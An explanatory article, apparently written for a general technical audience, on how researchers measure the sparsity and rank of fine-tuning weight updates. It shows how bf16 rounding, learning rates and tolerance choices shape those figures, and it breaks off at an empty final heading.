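# Measuring the sparsity and rank of fine-tuning weight updates

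## What do sparsity and rank say about a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns text into predictions. Subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones gives the weight update, written ΔW. A model with eight billion weights has an update with eight billion entries, so researchers summarise it. Update sparsity is the share of weights that count as unchanged between two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Rank is the number of independent directions that the update uses. Researchers also measure overlap, which is whether separate training runs changed the same weights.

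A fine-tuning update can be sparse even when the resulting model is not. If none of a model's weights are zero and fine-tuning changes a tenth of them, the finished model still has almost no zeros. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* when they define update sparsity, because "sparse" in machine learning usually describes a network with most of its weights at zero.

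### Layers, matrices and ΔW

A language model is a stack of layers with the same design. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer revises these vectors by multiplying them by matrices of weights.

Four of the matrices belong to attention, which moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices, Q and K, produce vectors whose match determines how much one token draws on another. The value matrix, V, produces the content that passes between them, and the output matrix, O, converts the result into the form the next step needs. The remaining matrices form the feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Alibaba's open Qwen models have three of these per layer, called gate, up and down, which brings the total to seven. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) therefore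 measures 168 matrices in the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 252 in the larger Qwen3-8B.

Fine-tuning produces one update, ΔW, for each weight matrix. Sparsity can be computed for a single matrix or for a whole model, since one can pool the entries of every ΔW and count the zeros. Rank is defined only for a single matrix, so a "rank" for a whole model is an average over its matrices. Sparsity and rank figures may also cover different weights. Altaf excludes the embeddings (the table that converts tokens into vectors) and the output head that produces predictions, while some sparsity studies include both.

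### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers that people or another model wrote in advance. Each training step raises the probability that the model would produce those answers, token by token.

In reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. For mathematics and code, the grader is often a program that checks the result. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a score of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one.

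Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as RL, and several later studies follow them, even though it needs no separate reward model and usually no newly generated answers.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) warns against assuming that any difference between an SFT checkpoint and an RL checkpoint comes from who wrote the answers. SFT and RL runs also tend to differ in their objective, in how much feedback each answer provides and in their optimisation settings, and comparisons of public checkpoints mix all of these together.

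The learning rate is the setting that matters most for what follows. All three methods compute a gradient, which records for each weight how the training objective would respond to a small change in it. Under the simplest rule, the step is the gradient times the learning rate η. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative of it instead. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (m̂) and one of their squares (v̂), and moves the weight by

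η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the gradient for some weight stays at a steady value g. Then m̂ is g, √v̂ is the size of g, and the fraction comes to 1 in size, so the weight moves by η per step whether g is 0.001 or 10. If the gradient keeps switching sign, the positive and negative values cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, and the step shrinks towards zero. Larger steps are possible only within limits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that under the default settings of PyTorch, the standard training library, no Adam step can exceed ten times the learning rate, and they expect the typical step to stay close to η itself.

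Under Adam, then, the learning rate is roughly the step size, and RL and SFT use very different learning rates. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes training recipes with a learning rate of 0.000001 for RL and one fifty times as large, 0.00005, for SFT.

### How a computer stores a weight

Developers run and release most models in bfloat16, or bf16, a format that spends 16 bits on each number. *ZipCCL* (2026) names Llama 3, Qwen and Mistral among the models that use it, and gives its structure: one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction known as the mantissa, which combine as

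(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa.

In a bf16 number, the exponent sets a power of two, and the mantissa determines which of 128 evenly spaced values between that power and the next is stored. For example, 0.01 lies between 2⁻⁷ (0.0078125) and 2⁻⁶ (0.015625). The nearest of the 128 values in that interval is 0.0078125 × (1 + 36/128), or about 0.0100098, so the computer stores that instead. The closest other values bf16 can represent are about 0.000061 away on either side.

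This gap between neighbours is the rounding step (also called a ULP, for "unit in the last place"). Every interval between consecutive powers of two holds 128 positions. Each interval is twice as wide as the one below it, so its rounding step is also twice as large.

| Number | Rounding step just above it | Step as a share of the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00000000745 | 0.75% |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.61% |
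| 1 | 0.0078 | 0.78% |
| 10 | 0.0625 | 0.63% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 0.78% |

The step between adjacent bf16 numbers varies widely in absolute size, but it is always between about 0.4% and 0.8% of the number itself, which is why people say bf16 has two to three significant decimal digits. The weights of real models are close in size to the number in the second row. Miahi and Belilovsky found median weight magnitudes between 0.0098 and 0.0177 across five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

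Bf16 is coarse, but it is appealing because of its range. It has eight exponent bits, the same as an ordinary 32-bit number, and drops 16 bits of the mantissa, as *Leveraging the bfloat16 Artificial Intelligence Datatype For Higher-Precision Computations* (2019) describes. Very large and very small values can therefore still be represented after conversion, and developers can halve the memory for each number without retuning their training runs.

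Coarse weights do cause trouble for the optimiser, because its steps can be much smaller than the gaps between the values a weight can take. The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights at higher precision. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) introduced this for FP16, an older 16-bit format. The optimiser updates 32-bit master weights, and at each step the model computes with a copy rounded to 16 bits. Without the master weights, one network in that paper lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms. RL systems work in much the same way today. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examined six open-source RL frameworks, and in every one the optimiser held 32-bit master weights while a separate program generated answers from a rounded bf16 copy.

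If Adam pushes the earlier weight of 0.0100098 upwards by 0.000001 at every step, the master weight changes each time. The bf16 copy stays the same for 30 steps, because the master has not yet passed the midpoint to the next bf16 value, and then jumps by 0.000061 on the 31st. Comparing checkpoints after 20 steps would therefore show a change in the master weight but not in the bf16 copy. Published checkpoints are usually bf16, so for most models outsiders can examine only the rounded copy.

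### Singular values, and two toy matrices

A matrix takes in a vector and produces another. Any matrix, however complicated, is a sum of simple pieces, each of which picks up one direction in the input and writes to one direction in the output with a certain strength. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The strengths are the singular values. In symbols,

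ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ an output direction and σᵢ the singular value, in order from the strongest down. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. It cannot exceed the smaller side of the matrix, and a matrix that reaches this limit has full rank. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, which researchers call the energy of the matrix. One can therefore ask what share of an update's total size each direction holds.

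Sparsity is the fraction of entries in ΔW that are zero, and rank is the number of linearly independent rows or columns. Two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices show how much these measures can differ.

The first matrix has ones along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Of its million entries, 999,000 are zero, so its sparsity is 99.9%. But its rank is 1,000, the highest possible, because no row is a linear combination of the others. All 1,000 singular values equal 1.

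The second matrix contains only ones, so its sparsity is 0%. But all its columns are identical, so it can write to only one output direction. Its rank is therefore one, and its single nonzero singular value is 1,000. *LoGRA* (2026), which proposes a more efficient form of RL training, states the general rule that an update has rank at most r if every column is a linear combination of the same r columns.

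Either kind of structure would save storage space. A sparse update can be stored as the positions and values of the entries that changed, and a low-rank update as two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. At rank 8, an update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular method for fine-tuning with limited resources, makes the update low-rank by freezing the original weights and training only the thin matrices.

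Both definitions depend on whether values are exactly zero, so tiny changes to a matrix can greatly alter its measured sparsity or rank. Adding a millionth to every entry of the diagonal matrix reduces its sparsity from 99.9% to zero. Adding a millionth to each diagonal entry of the all-ones matrix raises its rank from one to 1,000, although one direction still holds practically all of the energy. Neither change would much affect a model that used the matrix. Researchers therefore have to choose how small a change, or how weak a direction, to ignore.

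### Why researchers measure updates

Researchers study the sparsity and rank of weight updates partly to learn what training does to a model. According to Altaf, a low-rank update suggests a small, targeted change, while a full-rank update suggests a diffuse one. This bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which proposes that alignment training mostly teaches a model which style to answer in. If that were true, one might expect the training to change the weights in a small and orderly way, and several groups have looked for such a change.

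Others want to know how RL differs from SFT. Several studies have found that RL does less damage to a model's existing abilities, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this may be because it changes far fewer weights. The answer also affects training costs, because RL requires the model to generate new answers throughout training, whereas SFT can reuse a fixed set. Piskorz and colleagues argue that if the supposed benefits of RL-style data come from other training settings, developers may often be paying for generation they do not need.

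The most practical reason to measure sparsity and rank is to make training more efficient. In large RL systems, the machines that update the weights must repeatedly send them to the machines that generate answers. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run spread over distant sites in which each transfer of a 32-billion-weight model (62 gigabytes) took 14 minutes on average. Sending only the bf16 values that changed cuts the transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, without losing information. Rank measurements can also help make training more efficient. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the singular values of LoRA updates to choose optimiser settings for each kind of training. Knowing the shape of an update can also help researchers avoid unsuitable shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues found that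 a rule for picking which weights to train, borrowed from SFT, gave the worst results of those they tried in RL.

### Three headlines

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL changes only 5–30% of a model's weights, and that these sparse updates are "nearly full-rank". Later that year, Bai and colleagues reported that about 98% of the weights change under both RL and SFT.

The first and third findings can both be true of one update, as the diagonal matrix shows. The third is still surprising given a report, cited by Zhu and colleagues, that rank-one LoRA adapters can match full training in RL. The first two are harder to reconcile. They concern the same kind of training and model, but the share of changed weights is at least three times as high in one as in the other.

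Researchers also disagree about why RL updates would be sparse. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) lists four existing explanations: training data close to the model's own outputs, the geometry of the pretrained weights, limited numerical precision, and the choice of optimiser. It adds a fifth, that most weights have little effect on the relative probabilities of likely tokens and so receive small gradients when the model trains on its own outputs.

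## When does a weight count as changed?

Mukherjee and colleagues define the update sparsity between a starting model θ⁰ and a fine-tuned model θ¹ as

sparsity(θ⁰, θ¹) = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n,

where n is the number of weights and ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that are not zero. If two billion of a model's eight billion weights differ between the checkpoints, the update sparsity is 75%.

The formula compares only the first and last checkpoints, so a weight that changes and later returns to its starting value counts as unchanged. In a run of PRIME, an RL method that rewards the steps of an answer as well as its result, Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that 72% of the weights never changed and another 8% changed but returned to their starting values. The measured sparsity is therefore about 80%.

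The formula also depends on when a difference counts as zero, and researchers have used three different tests for that.

### Absolute, relative and bitwise tests

Mukherjee and colleagues treat two bf16 values as equal if they differ by no more than an absolute tolerance of 0.00001, "to account for numerical precision limits", and note that PyTorch has the same default for gradient checking. Gradient checking is a different case, though, because it compares a derivative from a formula with an estimate from small changes to the input, and the estimate always has some error. Stored weights have no such error. If training doesn't change a weight, both files hold the same 16 bits for it and the difference is exactly zero. *Sparsity Curse* (June 2026), a study of merging RL-trained models, still applied the 0.00001 threshold to bf16 checkpoints.

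Zhu and colleagues use a relative tolerance instead. For them a weight w and its fine-tuned value ŵ are equal if

|ŵ − w| ≤ η · max(|w|, |ŵ|), with η = 0.001.

(This η is not the learning rate, which shares the letter.) The permitted difference is 0.1% of the larger value, so it scales with the weight, much as the rounding step does.

Miahi and Belilovsky round the weights to bf16 and count a weight as unchanged only if all 16 bits are the same. This test needs no threshold, and it suits their goal of lossless transfer between machines.

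### Why a 0.1% tolerance is the same as exact equality

Zhu and colleagues prove that the relative and bitwise tests always agree on bf16 checkpoints for any η below 2⁻⁹, or about 0.195%. The proof uses the minimum distance between two different bf16 numbers.

Take two different positive bf16 numbers that both lie between 2^e and 2^(e+1). With 128 rounding steps in the interval, each step is 2^(e−7) wide, and the two numbers are at least one step apart. The larger of them is less than 2^(e+1). Their difference, as a share of the larger number, is therefore more than

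2^(e−7) / 2^(e+1) = 2⁻⁸, or about 0.39%.

Two numbers on either side of a power of two also differ by at least 2⁻⁸ of the larger. The difference is exactly 2⁻⁸ of the larger when the pair is the power of two itself and the number just below it. Zhu and colleagues state that the difference is strictly greater than 2⁻⁸ of the larger here too, which is a small slip, but their proof does not depend on it. If the two numbers have opposite signs, or if one of them is zero, the difference is at least 100% of the larger.

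Two different bf16 numbers always differ by at least 0.39% (2⁻⁸), so a test with a 0.1% tolerance never treats them as equal. Two equal numbers differ by zero and count as equal under any tolerance. Any tolerance η below 2⁻⁸ would also work for stored bf16 values.

The equivalence no longer holds with a looser tolerance. If η were 1%, every one-step change would count as no change, because one rounding step is always less than 1% of the weight. A two-step change would count for some weights and not for others, depending on where they sat between two powers of two. The result would be the share of weights that moved by more than 1%, which may be useful but differs from the share whose stored value changed.

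The equivalence also requires both checkpoints to be in bf16. 32-bit numbers are spaced 65,536 times more finely, so a 0.1% tolerance covers thousands of rounding steps and acts as a threshold on the size of the change. *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026), a study of models that control robots, uses a 0.1% cutoff as such a threshold, on the grounds that gradient-based training rarely leaves a weight exactly where it was. The cutoff excludes small changes from the count if the weights are 32-bit, but it excludes practically nothing if they are bf16, because that format cannot represent a change that small.

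### What an absolute tolerance misses

The absolute test can miss changes to small weights because its tolerance stays fixed while the gap between neighbouring bf16 values shrinks with the weight. Near 0.02, the gap is about 0.00012, twelve times the tolerance of 0.00001, so the test detects any stored change. Near 0.001, the gap is only about 0.0000076, which is below the tolerance, so a weight can move to the next bf16 value without the test detecting it.

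| Weight before | Weight after | Rounding steps moved | Difference | Absolute test (0.00001) | Relative test (0.1%) and bitwise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020020 | 0.020142 | 1 | 0.000122 | changed | changed |
| 0.000999 | 0.001007 | 1 | 0.0000076 | unchanged | changed |
| 0.000999 | 0.001015 | 2 | 0.0000153 | changed | changed |
| 0.000100 | 0.000110 | 20 | 0.0000095 | unchanged | changed |

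The weight in the last row grows by almost 10% and still counts as unchanged.

The absolute test can be wrong only for weights smaller than about 0.002, where the rounding step is 0.00001 or less. The step is 2^(e−7) for weights between 2^e and 2^(e+1), so 2^e can be at most 0.00128. The largest power of two that qualifies is 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.00098, and its interval ends at 2⁻⁹, about 0.00195. Above that point, the step is at least 0.000015 and the test gives the same result as bitwise comparison. Smaller weights can change by more steps undetected: one step for weights just below 0.00195, two just below 0.00098, five just below 0.00049 and ten just below 0.00024. A weight smaller than 0.000005 can even change sign undetected, as long as it stays that small.

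In many models, few weights are this small. Miahi and Belilovsky found the median weight magnitudes in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. If the weights follow a bell curve, those medians imply that roughly 6–11% of the weights are below the cutoff.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the absolute rule can either overstate or understate the number of unchanged weights. Their example of a false change is a weight that goes from 1,024.001 to 1,024.002. The difference of 0.001 exceeds the tolerance, but both numbers round to 1,024 in bf16. The example works only if someone applies the rule to higher-precision weights to learn whether their bf16 copies changed. In bf16, the rounding step between 1,024 and 2,048 is 8, so two bf16 checkpoints would both hold 1,024 and the rule would correctly report no change.

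Their example of a missed change does hold for stored weights. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 passes more than a hundred bf16 values on the way, but the difference is a tenth of the tolerance. Between two bf16 checkpoints, the absolute rule can therefore miss real changes and overstate sparsity. It can't understate sparsity, because identical values always have a difference of zero and never count as changed.

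This is consistent with the lower sparsity that Zhu and colleagues report for RL (36–92%, compared with 68.5–96% in Mukherjee and colleagues). But the two groups measured different models, so the choice of test may not explain the difference.

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so the effect of a change on the output depends on the size of the change, not on how it compares with the old weight. A shift of 0.000008 has little effect whether the weight is large or small, which is one argument for an absolute tolerance. But the usual tolerance filters out small changes only among small weights. For most weights, even the smallest possible stored change is above the tolerance, so every stored change counts. To apply evenly, a threshold would have to exceed the rounding step of nearly every weight. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, 95% of the weights are smaller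 than about 0.056, which would require a tolerance of about 0.00025, or 25 times the usual one.

### The same checkpoints at different tolerances

Mukherjee and colleagues tested how much the tolerance matters by measuring twelve fine-tuned models at four tolerances, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁸, a changed weight can be counted as unchanged only if its magnitude is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Hardly any weights are that small, so the results at this tolerance are close to what a bitwise comparison would give.

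The models were trained with several methods. PPO and GRPO are RL methods, like PRIME, and KTO, ORPO and SimPO are preference methods related to DPO. The table gives the percentage of weights that count as unchanged at three of the four tolerances. It leaves out 0.0000001 because the figures there are almost the same as at the strictest tolerance.

| Fine-tuned model and method | Original model | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | Total rise (points) |
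|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO | Mistral-7B | 59.4 | 60.3 | 89.1 | 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Base-SFT, SimPO | Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 63.6 | 91.4 | 28.9 |
| Math-Shepherd, PPO | Mistral-7B | 52.5 | 53.2 | 80.8 | 28.3 |
| Eurus-7B, KTO | Mistral-7B | 71.8 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 24.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | Llama 3.1 70B | 87.6 | 87.8 | 95.2 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT, SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 79.5 | 79.6 | 86.5 | 7.1 |
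| Llama-3-Instruct-8B, SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 71.1 | 76.4 | 5.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 76.1 | 81.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral ORPO beta | Mistral-7B | 73.2 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 3.8 |
| Mistral ORPO alpha | Mistral-7B | 50.4 | 50.5 | 53.2 | 2.8 |
| Eurus-2-7B, PRIME | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.3 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.5 | 0.4 |

The choice of tolerance hardly affects the result for DeepSeekMath. For Math-Shepherd, about half of the weights count as changed at the strictest tolerance, but only about a fifth do at the usual one. The relative drop is even larger for Eurus KTO, from 28% to 4%, so the usual tolerance excludes about six out of every seven changed weights.

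The tolerance can also reverse comparisons between models. Math-Shepherd's PPO update looks 12 points sparser than DeepSeekMath's GRPO update at a tolerance of 0.00001, but it is almost 16 points denser at the strictest tolerance. With the same change in tolerance, Eurus KTO goes from the sparsest of the twelve to the middle of the list. A ranking of training methods based on the 0.00001 figures would therefore partly reflect how many small weights each model has.

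Other comparisons depend less on the tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues observed that larger models in a family tend to have sparser updates, and the 70-billion-weight Tulu model has a sparser update than the 8-billion-weight one at every tolerance. The size of the difference varies, with the smaller model's share of changed weights about four times the larger model's at a tolerance of 0.00001 but only about twice at the strictest tolerance.

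The finding that RL changes 5–30% of the weights also depends on the tolerance. Among the models that appear in both the main results and this comparison, the strictest tolerance gives a range of about 12–48%. Mistral ORPO alpha, which is missing from the main results, falls outside the 5–30% range even at the usual tolerance, with 47% of its weights changed. The broader contrast with SFT still holds. At least 50% of the weights are unchanged in every case in the table, while the same authors found only 6–15% unchanged after SFT, and any error from the absolute test would have made those SFT figures too high.

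The paper's tables also give two different sparsities for Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO at the same setting, 86.5% in the main results and 76.4% in the tolerance comparison. The tolerance comparison lists 86.5% for Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT-SimPO. The most likely explanation is that the main table has the right number under the wrong model name.

### Why Mistral models are so sensitive

All four models whose sparsity rises by more than 20 points were built on Mistral-7B. This may be because Mistral-7B has unusually small weights, so more of them fall below the 0.002 cutoff.

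In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to the magnitudes of the weights in each matrix of twelve open models. The fit produces a scale, which is about 0.89 times the standard deviation for weights that follow a bell curve. Averaged over the attention output and feed-forward matrices, the scale was 0.0026 for Mistral-7B, 0.0097 for Llama 3 8B and 0.0138 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's weights are therefore typically about a quarter the size of Llama's and a fifth the size of Qwen's.

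If one treats each model's weights as a single bell curve, these scales imply that about half of Mistral-7B's weights lie below the cutoff, compared with 14% for Llama 3 8B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B. These estimates are rough because they replace many matrices with one average and leave out the query and key matrices. They still set a ceiling for each model, because the tolerance cannot hide changes in more weights than lie below the cutoff. The observed rises stay under these ceilings and follow the same order: 24–30 points for the four Mistral models, 5–7 for the 8-billion-weight Llama models and 2 for the Qwen model.

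Small weights would also explain why nearly all of the rise comes between tolerances of 0.000001 and 0.00001. At 0.000001, the cutoff is about 0.00024, and by the same estimate only 7% of Mistral's weights are smaller than the cutoff. At 0.00001, about half are smaller than the corresponding cutoff. This explanation is inferred from two separate sets of measurements. Confirming it would require counting the missed changes by weight size in the checkpoints.

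Small weights are only part of the explanation, because the two ORPO models also started from Mistral-7B and their sparsity rose by less than 4 points. In the table, the rise in sparsity between two tolerances is the share of weights whose change falls between those two sizes. About 28% of Math-Shepherd's weights changed by between 0.000001 and 0.00001, but fewer than 4% of the weights in either ORPO model did. Most of the ORPO weights that changed moved by more than 0.00001, which is enough for the absolute test to detect. A model's sparsity is therefore sensitive to the tolerance only if the model has many small weights and training changes them by small amounts. It is unclear why the ORPO changes were larger. Training may have had more to change in ORPO beta, which started directly from the base model without a separate SFT stage.

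### When two models count as identical

The choice of tolerance also affects claims that two training runs produced the same model. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model in full, noted which weights had changed, and then repeated the training with all other weights frozen. At the usual tolerance, the two final models agreed on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the models agreed on 100%, which the researchers take as evidence that the two runs converge to nearly the same values.

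A tolerance of 0.0001 is lenient for weights of this size. It raises the cutoff from 0.002 to about 0.016, and an estimated 85% or so of the weights in a model like Llama 3 8B are smaller than that, based on Ding's measurements. Any of them could differ by at least one rounding step and still count as identical. Interpreting the 100% result also requires knowing how many weights training moved by more than 0.0001. If it moved very few, the starting model would pass the same test.

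### Bitwise equality still depends on the interval and the format

Bitwise comparison removes the tolerance, but the result still depends on which two checkpoints are compared. Miahi and Belilovsky find that about 99% of bf16 weights stay the same from one RL training step to the next, and more than 98% over eight steps. These figures are consistent with a sparsity of 70% or 80% over a whole run, because different weights change at different times. Mukherjee and colleagues saw this in their PRIME run, where about 7% of the weights changed between one saved checkpoint and the next, but around 20% differed between the start and the end.

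The number format matters even more. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the weights of a 30-billion-weight Qwen model before and after individual updates in a GRPO run. Only 0.54% of the values stayed the same in the 32-bit master weights, while more than 99% did in the bf16 copy and 99.93% did in FP8, a coarser 8-bit format.

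## How much of the sparsity comes from rounding and small learning rates?

A weight can move during training without its bf16 value changing. Miahi and Belilovsky explain the sparsity of RL updates by comparing how far Adam moves a weight in one step with how far the weight has to move before it rounds to a different bf16 value. When a move is too small to change the bf16 value, they say rounding has absorbed it.

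### How rounding absorbs a small move

Converting a 32-bit number to bf16 rounds it to the nearest bf16 value, so a master weight that sits exactly on a bf16 value has to move half the gap between neighboring bf16 values before its bf16 copy changes. For weights between 2^e and 2^(e+1), half the gap is 2^(e−8), which is 1/256 of the weight at the bottom of the interval and close to 1/512 at the top. Miahi and Belilovsky use |w|/256 as a rule of thumb for this threshold.

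Under Adam, one step moves a weight by about the learning rate η. The step just reaches the threshold when

η = |w| / 256, or |w| = 256η.

At the learning rate of 0.000003 in their RL runs, this critical size is about 0.00077. A single step usually changes the bf16 copy of a weight smaller than that, but is usually lost to rounding if the weight is larger. In the five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they measured, 94.8–97.6% of the weights are larger. Based on weight sizes alone, roughly 95–98% of the bf16 values should therefore stay the same from one step to the next.

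By this rule, a weight of 0.01 has to move about 0.000039, which takes 13 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction. The exact number is 11, because half a rounding step near 0.01 is 0.0000305 and 11 steps add up to 0.000033.

Master weights accumulate small updates until they are large enough to change the bf16 copy. Pure bf16 training has no master weights, so when the optimiser adds a small update to the stored bf16 value, the sum rounds back to that value and the update is lost. A thousand such updates in the same direction would leave the weight unchanged.

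The critical size is proportional to the learning rate, so recipes with different learning rates should produce very different sparsity. The table applies the rule to four learning rates researchers have used. Its last column estimates what share of Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights exceed the critical size, assuming a bell curve with the median that Miahi and Belilovsky measured. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the estimate agrees with their direct count of 96.2%.

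| Learning rate | Example | Critical size | Steps in one direction before a weight of 0.01 changes | Weights above the critical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | RL, Zhu and colleagues | 0.00026 | 31 | 99% |
| 0.000003 | RL, Miahi and Belilovsky | 0.00077 | 11 | 96% |
| 0.00002 | SFT, Altaf | 0.0051 | 2 | 76% |
| 0.00005 | SFT, Bai and colleagues | 0.0128 | 1 | 45% |

At the SFT learning rate in the last row, more than half of the weights can change in a single step. So RL and SFT updates would differ in sparsity even if both methods pushed the same weights in the same directions.

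### How far one Adam step can go

The rule assumes that an Adam step is about as large as the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky's proof that no step exceeds ten times the learning rate compares Adam's two running averages. Both are weighted averages over the past gradients gᵢ:

m̂ = Σ pᵢgᵢ and v̂ = Σ qᵢgᵢ²,

where the shares pᵢ add up to 1, and so do the shares qᵢ. The average of the squares has a longer memory, so it gives recent gradients a smaller share. Under PyTorch's defaults, once training is well under way, the newest gradient has a share of 0.1 in m̂ and 0.001 in v̂. For older gradients the two shares are less lopsided. Every qᵢ is therefore at least pᵢ/100, and

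v̂ ≥ (1/100) Σ pᵢgᵢ² ≥ (1/100) m̂².

The second inequality holds because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Taking square roots gives |m̂| / √v̂ ≤ 10. Many developers, including those of Llama and DeepSeek, weight recent squares more heavily, giving the newest gradient a share of 0.05. The same argument then gives a limit of √2, or about 1.41.

The limit of 10 is loose because the first inequality is exact only if all the gradient comes in the newest step, while the second is exact only if the gradient is constant. A sharper calculation gives a maximum of about 7.27. Miahi and Belilovsky also tried to approach the limit with an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a run of large ones. The ratio peaked at 6.57 after 12 large gradients, then fell back towards 1.

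They argue that RL training doesn't contain such quiet periods, because almost every weight receives a nonzero gradient at every step. That doesn't quite rule them out, since a gradient can be nonzero and still tiny, and they say they haven't yet measured the ratio during training. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the ratio. Steps of ten times the learning rate would raise the critical size to about 0.0077, still below the median weight in all five models.

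### What changes in a single step

Miahi and Belilovsky tested the explanation by training the five models with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, for 400 steps with four random seeds. Fewer than 1% of the gradients were exactly zero, so sparse gradients can't explain why about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same at each step. Even in the least sparse steps, more than 98% of the weights didn't change.

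According to one appendix, these were pure bf16 runs, although most RL systems keep 32-bit master weights. When the measurement was repeated on Qwen2.5-1.5B with master weights, more than 99.4% of the bf16 values stayed the same per step.

As the learning rate rose from zero to 0.000003 over the first 20 training steps, the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to a low of about 98%. It then recovered to 99–99.5% over the next 20 to 30 steps, although the learning rate stayed constant. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's averages, since m̂ reacts faster than v̂ to growing gradients and makes early updates temporarily larger than the learning rate. The learning rate is thus the main influence on per-step sparsity here, but not the only one.

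They also checked whether sparsity depends on training on answers from the current model. When they generated new answers only every 32 updates, per-step sparsity still exceeded 98.5%. This is a fairly mild test because even the oldest answers came from a recent version of the same model.

The most direct evidence that rounding contributes to the sparsity comes from *SparseRL-Sync*, which compared number formats. An average update changed nearly every 32-bit master weight but fewer than 1% of the bf16 values. In FP16, which has three more mantissa bits than bf16, 2.43% of the values changed, about four times the share in bf16.

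The results barely depended on the RL method. In every case, 99.4–99.7% of the 32-bit weights changed, compared with 0.6–0.7% of the bf16 weights. The tests covered GRPO, two related algorithms, running training and answer generation at the same time, and training on multi-step agent tasks. Since the two formats differ only in how they round the same numbers, rounding must account for the gap.

The 32-bit count is also limited, because it counts a shift of a billionth the same as a shift of a thousandth. It shows that nearly every weight moved, but not that they moved by similar amounts.

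### From one step to a whole run

Rounding can absorb a single update, but that doesn't explain why so many weights end a run with the same bf16 value they started with. Zhu and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.000001 for 150 to 320 training steps, depending on the model, with four updates per step, or 600 to 1,280 updates in total. A weight that moved by 0.000001 in the same direction every time would travel at least 0.0006, which is about ten rounding steps for a weight near 0.01. If every weight moved this way, practically all of them would change.

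Weights can stay unchanged if their gradients keep reversing direction, as RL gradients appear to do. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the running average of past gradients with each new gradient using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL. This suggests that small updates would add up in SFT and largely cancel in RL.

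If every update moved a weight by the learning rate in a random direction, the weight would typically end up about √n times the learning rate from its starting value after n updates, instead of n times. At a learning rate of 0.000001, that distance is 0.000024 after 600 updates and 0.000036 after 1,280. Half a bf16 rounding step near 0.01 is 0.0000305, so about 60–80% of weights of that size would end the run with their original bf16 value. This rough calculation ignores any steady trend in the gradients and the variation in weight sizes, but its result falls within the 36–92% range that Zhu and colleagues found in RL-trained models. Random updates, a small learning rate and rounding could therefore produce roughly the observed sparsity even if RL had no preference for particular weights.

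Miahi and Belilovsky's run with master weights also suggests that many updates cancel each other out. The median weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 0.0177, where neighbouring bf16 values are 0.000122 apart. If a weight of this size moved 0.000003 per step in one direction, its bf16 value would change about once every 41 steps, so about 2.5% of such weights would change at each step. In the run, fewer than 0.6% of all weights changed at each step.

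### What happens without the rounding

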